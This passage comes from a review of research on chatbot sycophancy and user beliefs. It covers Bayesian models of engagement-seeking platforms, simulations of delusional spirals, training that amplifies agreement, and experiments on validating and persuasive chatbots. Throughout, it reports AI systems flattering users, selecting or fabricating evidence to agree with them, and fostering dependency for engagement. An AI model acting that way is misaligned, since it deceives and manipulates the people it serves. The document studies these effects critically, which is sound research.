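The strategy makes the user better off, although the paper also says that her payoff stays at 0.35. Accurate enough feelings would raise her payoff even without a chatbot, because she could act on them.

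| How often her feelings are right | Engagement, as printed | Engagement, recalculated | Her payoff with this strategy | Her payoff with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 15% | 37.5% | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Once her feelings are right more than about 71% of the time, this is no longer the chatbot's best strategy. At 80%, saying nothing would produce slightly more engagement, because 38% of users would feel unwell and engage unprompted. Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph shows an even better strategy, in which the chatbot sends either a mild reassurance or a strong warning. On its own, the reassurance would leave a user 20% sure that she needs support, and the warning would leave her 80% sure. Reassured users engage only if they feel unwell, and warned users engage whatever they feel. Engagement rises to 43%, and the user's payoff is 0.40, the same as with no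 chatbot.

Pahuja, Guo and Syed are right that self-knowledge limits manipulation, since engagement falls from 60% to 50% and then 43% as the user's feelings become more accurate. At 60% accuracy, she gains because the chatbot has to be more honest with her, but at 80% the whole gain comes from her own feelings.

The table below compares the variants. "Nothing" means that the user does no better than she would have done without the platform or chatbot.

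| Assumption | Predicted beliefs | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: all engagement pays | 92% sure, when she would have chosen 73% | Nothing |
| Only irrelevant material pays | 73% sure about her decision, plus beliefs she didn't want | Nothing |
| Small steps, two possibilities | 73% sure, as she would have chosen | The full gain of 0.24 |
| No limit on learning | Certain, as she would have chosen, but later | Nothing |
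| She underestimates the cost of her time by a quarter | 99.5% sure | A loss of 0.33 |
| She favours one answer more than the platform does | Certain, with confirmations of her view first | Nothing by her own odds |
| The sender wants a particular choice | Certain when she refuses, anywhere from barely persuaded to certain when she accepts | Anything from nothing to the full value of the answer |
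| The platform can't commit | As in the baseline | Nothing |
| Rival senders | Up to what she would have chosen, under some conditions | Up to the full gain |
| Misleading support chatbot | Certain that she is well, or 50% sure that she needs support | Nothing, and 0.15 less than with a truthful chatbot |
| The same, with feelings that are 60% accurate | Certain that she is well, or at least 50% sure that she needs support | 0.05 |

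## How selective agreement can mislead a rational user

Most users in these models know how the sender chooses its messages, which protects their beliefs, though not necessarily their time. Chandra and colleagues, whose flu-shot headlines appeared earlier, drop this assumption. Their chatbot tries only to make the user surer of whatever she has just said, not to hold her attention or win her over to a particular view. This can leave her 99% sure of a falsehood even if every headline it sends is true.

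### The rules of the model

The flu shot is safe throughout, and the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that the shot is dangerous, she voices doubts 60% of the time and calls it safe the other 40%.
2. The chatbot finds two new headlines, each alarming with probability 2/5 because the shot is safe.
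3. With probability π, the chatbot sends the headline that most raises her confidence in the opinion she stated. Otherwise it sends one of the two at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule.

The sycophancy rate π is 0 for an impartial chatbot and 1 for one that always favours agreeing with the user. A factual chatbot has to choose between the two headlines it found, while a fabricating one can make up a headline that agrees with the user.

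A naive user assumes that the chatbot is never sycophantic (π = 0). An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic but not how often, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. She then uses the conversation to judge both the chatbot and the shot.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. As calculated earlier, a naive user reaches 99% when she has heard twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones.

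### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a naive user talks to a factual chatbot with π = 1 and starts by saying she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot finds a study reporting no link to autism and a story about a child's severe allergic reaction, and sends her the story. She is now 60% sure that the shot is dangerous. Like the slanted chatbot earlier, this one had a 64% chance of finding something alarming to send.

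In the second round, she voices doubts with probability 0.6 and again has a 64% chance of hearing an alarming headline. If she calls the shot safe instead, she hears an alarming headline only when both are alarming, which has probability 0.16. Her overall chance of hearing one is

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.448

An alarming headline would take her to 69%, and a reassuring one would return her to 50%. The same calculation gave 0.40 at the start of the conversation, before she had stated an opinion, so the first alarming headline made a second one more likely.

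| Her belief that the shot is dangerous | Chance of an alarming headline: impartial chatbot | Factual chatbot, π = 1 | Fabricating chatbot, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

Once she is more than about 71% sure that the shot is dangerous, the factual chatbot is more likely to alarm her than to reassure her. This tipping point exists only if π is above about 42%, or about 17% for a fabricating chatbot. Below those rates, the headlines tend to point towards the truth whatever she believes, and she can become 99% sure that the shot is dangerous only through an unlucky run of headlines.

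Selective agreement can also help a user whose initial belief is correct. If the shot is safe and she is 69% sure of it, she hears fewer alarming headlines from a sycophantic chatbot than from an impartial one, so she tends to reach the truth sooner.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a similar threshold in a model where the user's belief changes continuously and tends to drift back to where it started. The threshold applies to how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes flattery. Below it, a user with no leaning stays undecided. At one and a half times the threshold, she settles at about 84% sure of one side or the other. She doesn't become certain because the drift back gets stronger as she becomes surer.

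### How often naive users spiral

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With naive users, a rate of 10% was enough to make catastrophic spirals significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even if the chatbot could send only true headlines. With a fabricating chatbot and a sycophancy rate of 100% (π = 1), half of the users spiralled. The replies then don't depend on the truth, so users are as likely to become convinced of the falsehood as of the truth.

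The model's rules also give exact rates for conversations with no time limit. These are somewhat higher than the rates within 100 rounds, because some users take longer to reach 99%.

| Sycophancy rate π | Naive users who spiral: fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

A ban on fabrication therefore helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem. The user's starting belief also matters. With a factual chatbot and π = 1, the chance of a spiral is 3% for a user who starts 31% sure that the shot is dangerous, and 42% for one who starts 69% sure.

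Fabrication could mislead people even without sycophancy. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that makes up headlines at random, regardless of what the user said. The sycophantic version caused more spirals at every fabrication rate above zero. When every headline is made up this way, a naive user's belief moves up or down at random, and she has about a 23% chance of reaching 99% confidence within 100 rounds, less than half the chance with the sycophantic fabricator.

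It is hard to say which row of the table describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70%, citing measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025). *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes those measurements in more detail. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed in only 14.7%. Neither figure is a direct measurement of π, which describes how a chatbot selects evidence over many rounds. With a fabricating chatbot and no time limit, 36% of naive users would spiral if π were 60%, compared with 6% if it were 15%.

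### Users who know that chatbots flatter

Informed users spiralled far less often than naive users in the simulations. Chandra and colleagues plot spiral rates on a scale marked up to 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users. With a fabricating chatbot, informed users' spiral rate was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 10% and 50%, but it fell again when π was 60% or higher because the sycophancy became easy to detect.

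A simpler case shows how a user detects fabricated agreement. Suppose she thinks 99% of chatbots are impartial and 1% always fabricate agreement, and she is talking to one of the 1%. She voices doubts in every round, and it always replies with an alarming headline. After five headlines she is 81% sure that the shot is dangerous. But an impartial chatbot would rarely agree with her so consistently, so she starts to give its headlines less weight. After ten headlines she is only 61% sure, and after twenty she is back to 50%. The chatbot could make her 99% sure only if she had initially thought that fewer than about one in 150,000 chatbots always fabricate agreement.

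A factual sycophant is harder to discount than a fabricating one because its headlines are real evidence. Even if the user knows that π is 1, an alarming headline sent in reply to her doubts should still multiply her odds of danger by about 1.3, as with the slanted chatbot. A headline from a known fabricator should leave her odds unchanged. Informed users in the simulations spiralled more often with factual chatbots than with fabricating ones, and significantly more often than the baseline once π reached 20%. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect than inventions. Another likely reason is that a user who has identified a fabricator stops becoming sure of anything, including falsehoods.

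### How ideal is the ideal user?

Chandra and colleagues claim in their paper's title that sycophantic chatbots cause spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". Commentators have emphasised the word "ideal". United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, for example, describes the simulated people as epistemically rigorous and not credulous or mentally unwell. That is misleading for the naive user. She applies Bayes's rule perfectly, but she is credulous in the ordinary sense because she never suspects that the chatbot chooses or invents its headlines to suit her.

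If the user's picture of the chatbot is correct, there is a strict limit on how often she can spiral. Take every conversation that brings her to 99% for the first time, cut off at that point. Since she started at 50%, each of these conversations must be at least 99 times as probable if the shot is dangerous as if it is safe:

P(conversation | dangerous) ≥ 99 × P(conversation | safe)

Her own statements don't affect this ratio, because she chooses them using only her current belief. Now add up the probabilities of all these conversations. The total on the left can't be more than 1, so

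P(reaching 99% | safe) ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

For any other threshold, the limit is ε/(1 − ε). It holds regardless of how long the conversation lasts or how the chatbot selects its headlines. Naive users assume the chatbot is impartial. When they are right, 0.8% of them spiral, which is within the limit. Half of them spiral with a complete fabricator, far above the limit, because their assumption is wrong.

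An informed user can spiral more than 1% of the time with a very sycophantic chatbot, even though her beliefs are sound on average. The limit applies only to the average over all the chatbots she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her chatbot is of a certain kind, up to about 10% of users like her could spiral with that kind, provided that few spiral with the others. If she thinks the chance is below 1%, the limit doesn't rule out all of them spiralling, although she may still detect the sycophancy as in the example above.

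The simulations therefore support the title in a limited sense. Sycophancy raises the spiral rate among informed users, but on average the rate can't exceed about 1%, which is how often anyone who is 99% sure should expect to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, and quote Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". By the same arithmetic, if an impartial chatbot had a billion users, more than seven million would spiral through bad luck alone. The model is more useful for comparing chatbots than for predicting how many people will be deluded.

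The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the idealised user as an upper limit on human robustness, which would mean that real people fare worse. It cites Eugene Torres, an accountant who recognised that his chatbot was flattering him and still came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. A user can know that a chatbot flatters them without knowing how much to discount each reply.

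But real people also have defences that the simulated user lacks. She hears only from the chatbot and stays for all hundred rounds, whereas a real user can ask a doctor or leave early. Many people also change their minds less than Bayes's rule requires. Someone whose log-odds changed half as much per headline would need a lead of 23 alarming headlines instead of 12.

### Two different senders

Hébert and Zhong's platform wants the user's attention, and it has to offer her something worth waiting for. The sycophantic chatbot has no aim beyond validation. It gains nothing from a longer conversation, and if she changes her mind, it starts supporting the opposite view. Any lasting conviction is a by-product of the feedback between her statements and its replies. (*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 paper, fits a two-way model of such influence to chat logs.)

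| | Engagement-maximising platform | Sycophantic chatbot with a naive user |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender wants | Her attention | Support for her latest statement |
| What she assumes about it | The truth | That it is impartial |
| How her belief changes | Not at all, then in one jump | In small steps, in either direction |
| How often she is right when very sure | As often as she expects | Less often than she expects |
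| Why the conversation goes on | She expects a useful answer | The model assumes it |

A researcher who knew the true answers could distinguish the two cases by checking how often confident users are right. With the factual sycophant at π = 1, about 15% of naive users become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with at most 1% of users who correctly understand the chatbot. Telling users how the sender works would improve the naive vaccine user's beliefs, but it wouldn't help the phone buyer, who already knows how the platform works and still gains nothing from her visit.

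Users can misunderstand the sender even when their average belief stays constant. In Batista and Griffiths's model, a sycophantic AI produces examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. With the flu shot, it would send an alarming headline 60% of the time after a user voiced doubts and 40% of the time after she called the shot safe. She expects this mixture, so the average belief across many users never moves, but each user grows increasingly certain of one side. A user who starts out 30% confident that the shot is dangerous has a 30% chance of becoming convinced of it, whether or not it is true.

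Users who understood this AI would ignore its examples and keep their original doubts. Impartial evidence would move their average belief towards the truth. A survey that measured only average belief would not detect the harm.

### Does engagement tuning produce sycophancy?

The model can't be used to answer this question, because Chandra and colleagues set the chatbot's sycophancy, π, by hand and keep it fixed during each conversation. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Gallacher has since extended the model so that the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction. In that version, sycophancy can arise by itself, and spirals happen faster. But this still leaves open whether agreement is what satisfies users.

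The most direct evidence that optimising for engagement produces selective agreement comes from training on ratings. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings learned to agree with extreme political opinions. OpenAI thinks that real ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. It has also seen the chatbot's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

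Several papers explain how training could amplify a slight preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between replies. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes how the reward model learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality if agreeable replies already tend to score well. Even a tiny bonus for agreement can then have a large effect. If half of all drafts agree with the user and the drafts are otherwise equally good, picking the highest-scoring of four will produce agreement 94% of the time.

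These arguments depend on people preferring agreement. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) states this as a condition of its proof that feedback can produce a sycophantic model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested the assumption in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026) by having a language model grade how agreeable the replies were in three large collections of human choices.

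| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. But in Chatbot Arena, the collection most like a product's own ratings, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply to such claims won 2.3 points less often than it lost. A company that trains on its users' votes may therefore train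 its model to agree with them in the disputes where they most need to hear another side.

All of this evidence is about approval, which is only one measure of engagement. The main evidence on return visits is what employees told reporters about HH, the ChatGPT version that brought users back more often and did too much to keep conversations going. The evidence linking session length to sycophancy is weaker still. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to prolong conversations but reported no measure of sycophancy. Rewarding length might even favour disagreement, since people will stay to argue. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, anger helped explain why participants sent more messages.

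Sycophancy can also come from choices that have little to do with engagement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs. A company might want a warm chatbot to keep people coming back, or just because warmth is pleasant.

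Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar problem when they used language models as judges in training. They chose values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy. A small model trained by judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 3 points more often than one trained by judges that played them down. Values chosen at random had mixed effects.

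The largest measured effect required no training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A chatbot that agrees more with someone after months of use may therefore be responding to what it has stored about them, even if it was never trained to keep them engaged.

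## What one conversation does to beliefs

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user can become 99% sure of a falsehood within a hundred rounds. In experiments, real people usually talk to a chatbot for three to ten minutes, and their opinions move by an average of about 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. The direction depends mostly on the chatbot's instructions. Chatbots told to agree make attitudes slightly more extreme, and those told to give accurate information move beliefs towards the truth. Ordinary chatbots tend to take the user's side, but there is little evidence that they make people's existing views more extreme.

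### Chatbots that agree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. Chance decided which of four versions each person got:

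- One had instructions to validate the person's view.
- One had instructions to question that view and suggest other perspectives.
- One had no special instructions.
- One, the control, talked about owning dogs and cats.

Extremity usually means distance from the middle of the scale, so a supporter and an opponent of gun control can both become more extreme. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

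The effect of validation is real but small. It would take somebody from 80 on a 100-point scale to about 83 at most.

A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some versions of the chatbot supplied facts for or against the person's view, while others only agreed or disagreed. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbot supplied facts. People's enjoyment, however, came from the validation.

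People enjoyed the validation, but their attitudes shifted because of the facts the chatbot selected. A company tuning for engagement could therefore, in principle, make a chatbot warm and affirming without having it select facts to suit the user. User ratings may not fully separate the two, however, since a thumbs-up for a validating reply also rewards whatever facts it contained.

Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Chandra and colleagues' naive user makes the same mistake. The validating chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

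Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal disputes in three experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Iyer, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports that some participants considered hypothetical disputes in which most human judges thought the person in their position was wrong. In those cases, becoming surer moved participants further from the majority view.

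The size of such effects depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If a chatbot that agrees with people raises extremity by 2.68 points and one that challenges them lowers it by 2.28, the two groups end up about five points apart, almost twice the effect of agreement alone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot as its main comparison because agreeing with people and challenging them may each have an effect.

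*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) varied a chatbot's agreement and tone separately. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted the person's opinion or stayed balanced, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. There was no control group that skipped the discussion. Average attitudes, measured on four seven-point scales, did not change significantly (p = 0.397). Supporters becoming more positive and sceptics becoming more negative would cancel out in the average, but most individuals also changed little or not at all.

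The study's result on trust was clearer. When the chatbot was complimentary, people rated it as less authentic if it agreed with them than if it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7). When its tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). Users may therefore find it easier to discount a chatbot that compliments them than one that calmly gives reasons why they are right.

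### Ordinary chatbots compared with no chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared deciding with a chatbot's advice to deciding alone, among 1,510 Americans and across thirty kinds of decision. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, and others did not, such as choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

Each participant faced ten of the decisions. After reading about a decision, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or giving a lot. Then they either made their choice at once or first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. One version imitated ordinary consumer chatbots. Another had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

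Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If chatbots push everyone further in the direction they already lean, the gap should grow. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% predicted that it would.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: on average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it still narrowed the gap between users with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. If gifts to strangers had a standard deviation of $1, for example, generous and stingy leaners would end up 22 cents closer together. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in ten of the thirty decisions and widened in one. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot (p = 0.34).

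The information the chatbot provided seems to explain the result. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when it stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and correct for it, like the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model. If a user expects six in ten arguments to favour her view regardless of the facts, she can treat an even split as evidence against it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

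The finding may not apply to every conversation. Most people have no settled view on how many hours to spend training an imaginary horse (one of the thirty decisions), so a few neglected facts can move them more easily than they could on gun control. The experiment also measured choices more than beliefs, and participants became more confident in their choices even as the gap narrowed. Time spent chatting made no difference to convergence, but the limit was four minutes, so this is almost no evidence about an evening-long session.

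### Which chatbot people prefer

A company that optimises for engagement will favour sycophancy only if users prefer it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to the validating ones. Fortune (2026) reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 13% more people were likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again than the non-sycophantic one.

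Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that participants rated a more sycophantic version of a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. After each conversation, participants were also asked whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and the answer took effect for a random 1% of them. They were slightly less inclined to choose the more sycophantic version again (p < 0.10).

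These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Ordinary chatbots already agree a lot, and people may prefer that amount to an argument without wanting more. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend over time. If users already get as much agreement as they want, companies competing for their attention have little reason to add more.

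But a choice made after three minutes may not reliably predict what brings people back for months. According to OpenAI employees, people returned more often to HH, the overeager version of ChatGPT. The experiments also assigned people to chatbots at random, whereas outside the laboratory someone who dislikes being challenged can switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The people who would gain most from a chatbot that questions their views may therefore be the least likely to use one.

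### Chatbots that persuade

A persuasive chatbot argues for a fixed position, whatever the user thinks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and in the average condition they moved opinions by 9.4 points.

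A 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. But a conversation has room for more arguments, so this doesn't show that the same content is more convincing when spread over several turns.

The largest gains came from how the models had learned to reply and from what instructions they received:

- An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive.
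- A reward model raised the effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It worked like Chai's, except that it picked the draft most likely to change the person's mind, from among at least twelve.
- OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were of similar size. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed in training.

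Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

All three changes also made the models less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model cut the share by 2.2 percentage points on the open models. The newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate.

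The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and make more mistakes as they do so. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on policy, so they didn't test whether participants came to believe the false claims.

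Picking replies for their effect on people made the replies less accurate, even though nobody rewarded inaccuracy. Optimising for engagement by picking replies that prolong a conversation could have the same side effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Chatbots that inform

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) gave their chatbots no side to argue. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six leading models. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, such as free college tuition or new nuclear plants, while a control group discussed travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

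The researchers compared the chatbots' effects with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. This is encouraging, although an opinion that agrees with a deliberative poll can still be wrong.

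The spread of opinion, measured by its standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it rose by about 0.1, but the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. An average can move toward informed opinion while individuals move apart. For example, if two people start at 4 and 6 and end at 4 and 8, their average rises from 5 to 6 and the distance between them doubles.

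Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that citizens in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them. The six models had similar effects on beliefs, even though participants enjoyed some of them much more than others.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate claims that were definitely true or false on a five-point scale. The study took place around the 2024 American election, and the claims covered topics such as immigration and inflation. People then saw answers from either three other participants or two participants and a chatbot, and could change their rating. Those who saw the chatbot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group.

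The researchers had told the chatbot which answer was correct, and it sent a single message tailored to the reader's likely tastes in news and argument. The result shows that a well-informed chatbot can correct people, but it does not show that an ordinary chatbot would be well informed.

Participants could also choose three of six sources to follow in the next round. About 38% followed the chatbot in all three rounds and 30% never did. If participants had chosen at random, both figures would have been 12.5%, so a large group consistently preferred the accurate chatbot and a somewhat smaller one consistently avoided it.

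The best-known example of correction is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) write in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* that the chatbot in that study helped people reject conspiracy theories through detailed conversations with counterarguments tailored to each person. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked with others on a 2026 paper about the opposite case, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The same kind of system can persuade people to reject a conspiracy theory or to believe one, depending on its instructions.

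### Moving along a scale or to its end

How far people's attitudes move is a poor measure of how extreme they become. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that their most persuasive combination of methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26 points. Someone who started at 20 would end up at 46, close to neutral. A validating chatbot that moves someone from 80 to 83 has a far smaller effect but makes their attitude more extreme.

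Wu and colleagues draw a related distinction between a belief switch, in which a person changes sides, and a belief shift, in which their conviction grows or weakens. They showed 304 people single AI replies to factual claims and matters of opinion. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also shifted people's conviction but persuaded fewer of them to change sides.

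| Experiment | Comparison | Average effect | Direction on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, validating chatbot | Conversation about pets | 2.7 points more extreme | Towards the ends |
| Rathje and colleagues, questioning chatbot | Conversation about pets | 2.3 points less extreme | Towards the middle |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No conversation | Gap between leanings 0.22 standard deviations smaller | Opposite leanings closer together |
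| Hackenburg and colleagues, average persuasive chatbot | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | Towards the chatbot's position |
| Hewitt and colleagues, discussion partner | Conversation about travel | Spread up by about 0.1 on a 0–10 scale, not clearly more than in the control group | Uncertain |
| Proma and colleagues, chatbot given the answer | Other people's answers only | 0.25 points more accurate on a five-point scale | Towards the correct end |

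In the last row, a more extreme answer is a better one, because the statements were either true or false. Researchers can tell whether a belief became more accurate when the claim can be checked, but on gun control they can tell only whether an attitude became stronger. The results of Rathje and colleagues therefore can't show that people came to believe something false.

Chatbots can influence people even on questions with a checkable answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between decisions with and without a correct answer. They also cite evidence from Batista and Griffiths that AI can heighten confirmation bias in Peter Wason's task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The task has a correct answer, but examples that fit a person's guess can stop them from finding it.

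A small average change can also hide large individual changes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points. Some of this variation is probably due to careless use of the slider. The rest could include the sudden jumps that Hébert and Zhong predict, but one rating before the conversation and one after can't show whether a belief changed suddenly or gradually.

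### Expert consensus or another social media

In 2026, commentators disagreed about chatbots' political effects. In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. He found that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. He called this effect "technocratising", a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to an essay by Dan Williams.

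A week later UnHerd (2026) published a reply that called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of basic social science. Brady and Finkel, who also objected, accept that chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs, but point out that researchers built those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. They argue that a chatbot optimised for engagement would instead validate a user's political grievances.

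Brady and Finkel are right that the chatbots in the experiments by Costello's and Proma's groups were instructed to challenge people. But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot had no such instruction, and it still brought opposite leanings closer together. The discussion partners in DeliberationBench weren't told to challenge anyone either. They shifted average opinion in a way that fits Burn-Murdoch's view, but they left the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged, which his view doesn't explain.

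The two sides are also partly talking about different chatbots. Burn-Murdoch tested existing products, while Brady and Finkel predict how advertising will change future ones. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that a company's training can change a model's influence and accuracy within months, so evidence that today's chatbots moderate opinion may not apply to the next version. The prediction that training will move towards flattery has weaker support, since people did not prefer the extra sycophancy in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

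*AI Pandering* (2026) uses simulated users with different politics to test whether ChatGPT and Grok give them different pictures of political reality. Audits like this can reveal a slant in the replies, but they can't show whether it changes people's beliefs, because the users are simulated.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot trained for longer sessions and then measured their beliefs. The tests at Chai and the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement but not beliefs.

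Shen and colleagues came closest to testing a chatbot optimised for engagement. They gave GPT-4o hidden incentives, including one to increase dependency and engagement. If a user said she was lonely, for instance, the chatbot might present itself as the one place she could turn to, and the researchers measured her belief that AI can provide emotional support. However, they gave the chatbot this aim through instructions, not training. They analysed how well software can predict changes in belief, and didn't isolate the effect of the engagement incentive.

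The missing experiment would not need to be unusually large. If beliefs varied as much as they did among Shen and colleagues' participants, about 1,060 people per chatbot would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point effect, the size Rathje and colleagues found for validation.

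## What happens over weeks and months

Studies of extended use seem to conflict, but they involved different people and chatbots that were doing different things. The chat logs of people who became deluded over several weeks contain beliefs far more extreme than any produced in a ten-minute experiment. But in a trial with more than three thousand people, eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their views barely changed those views.

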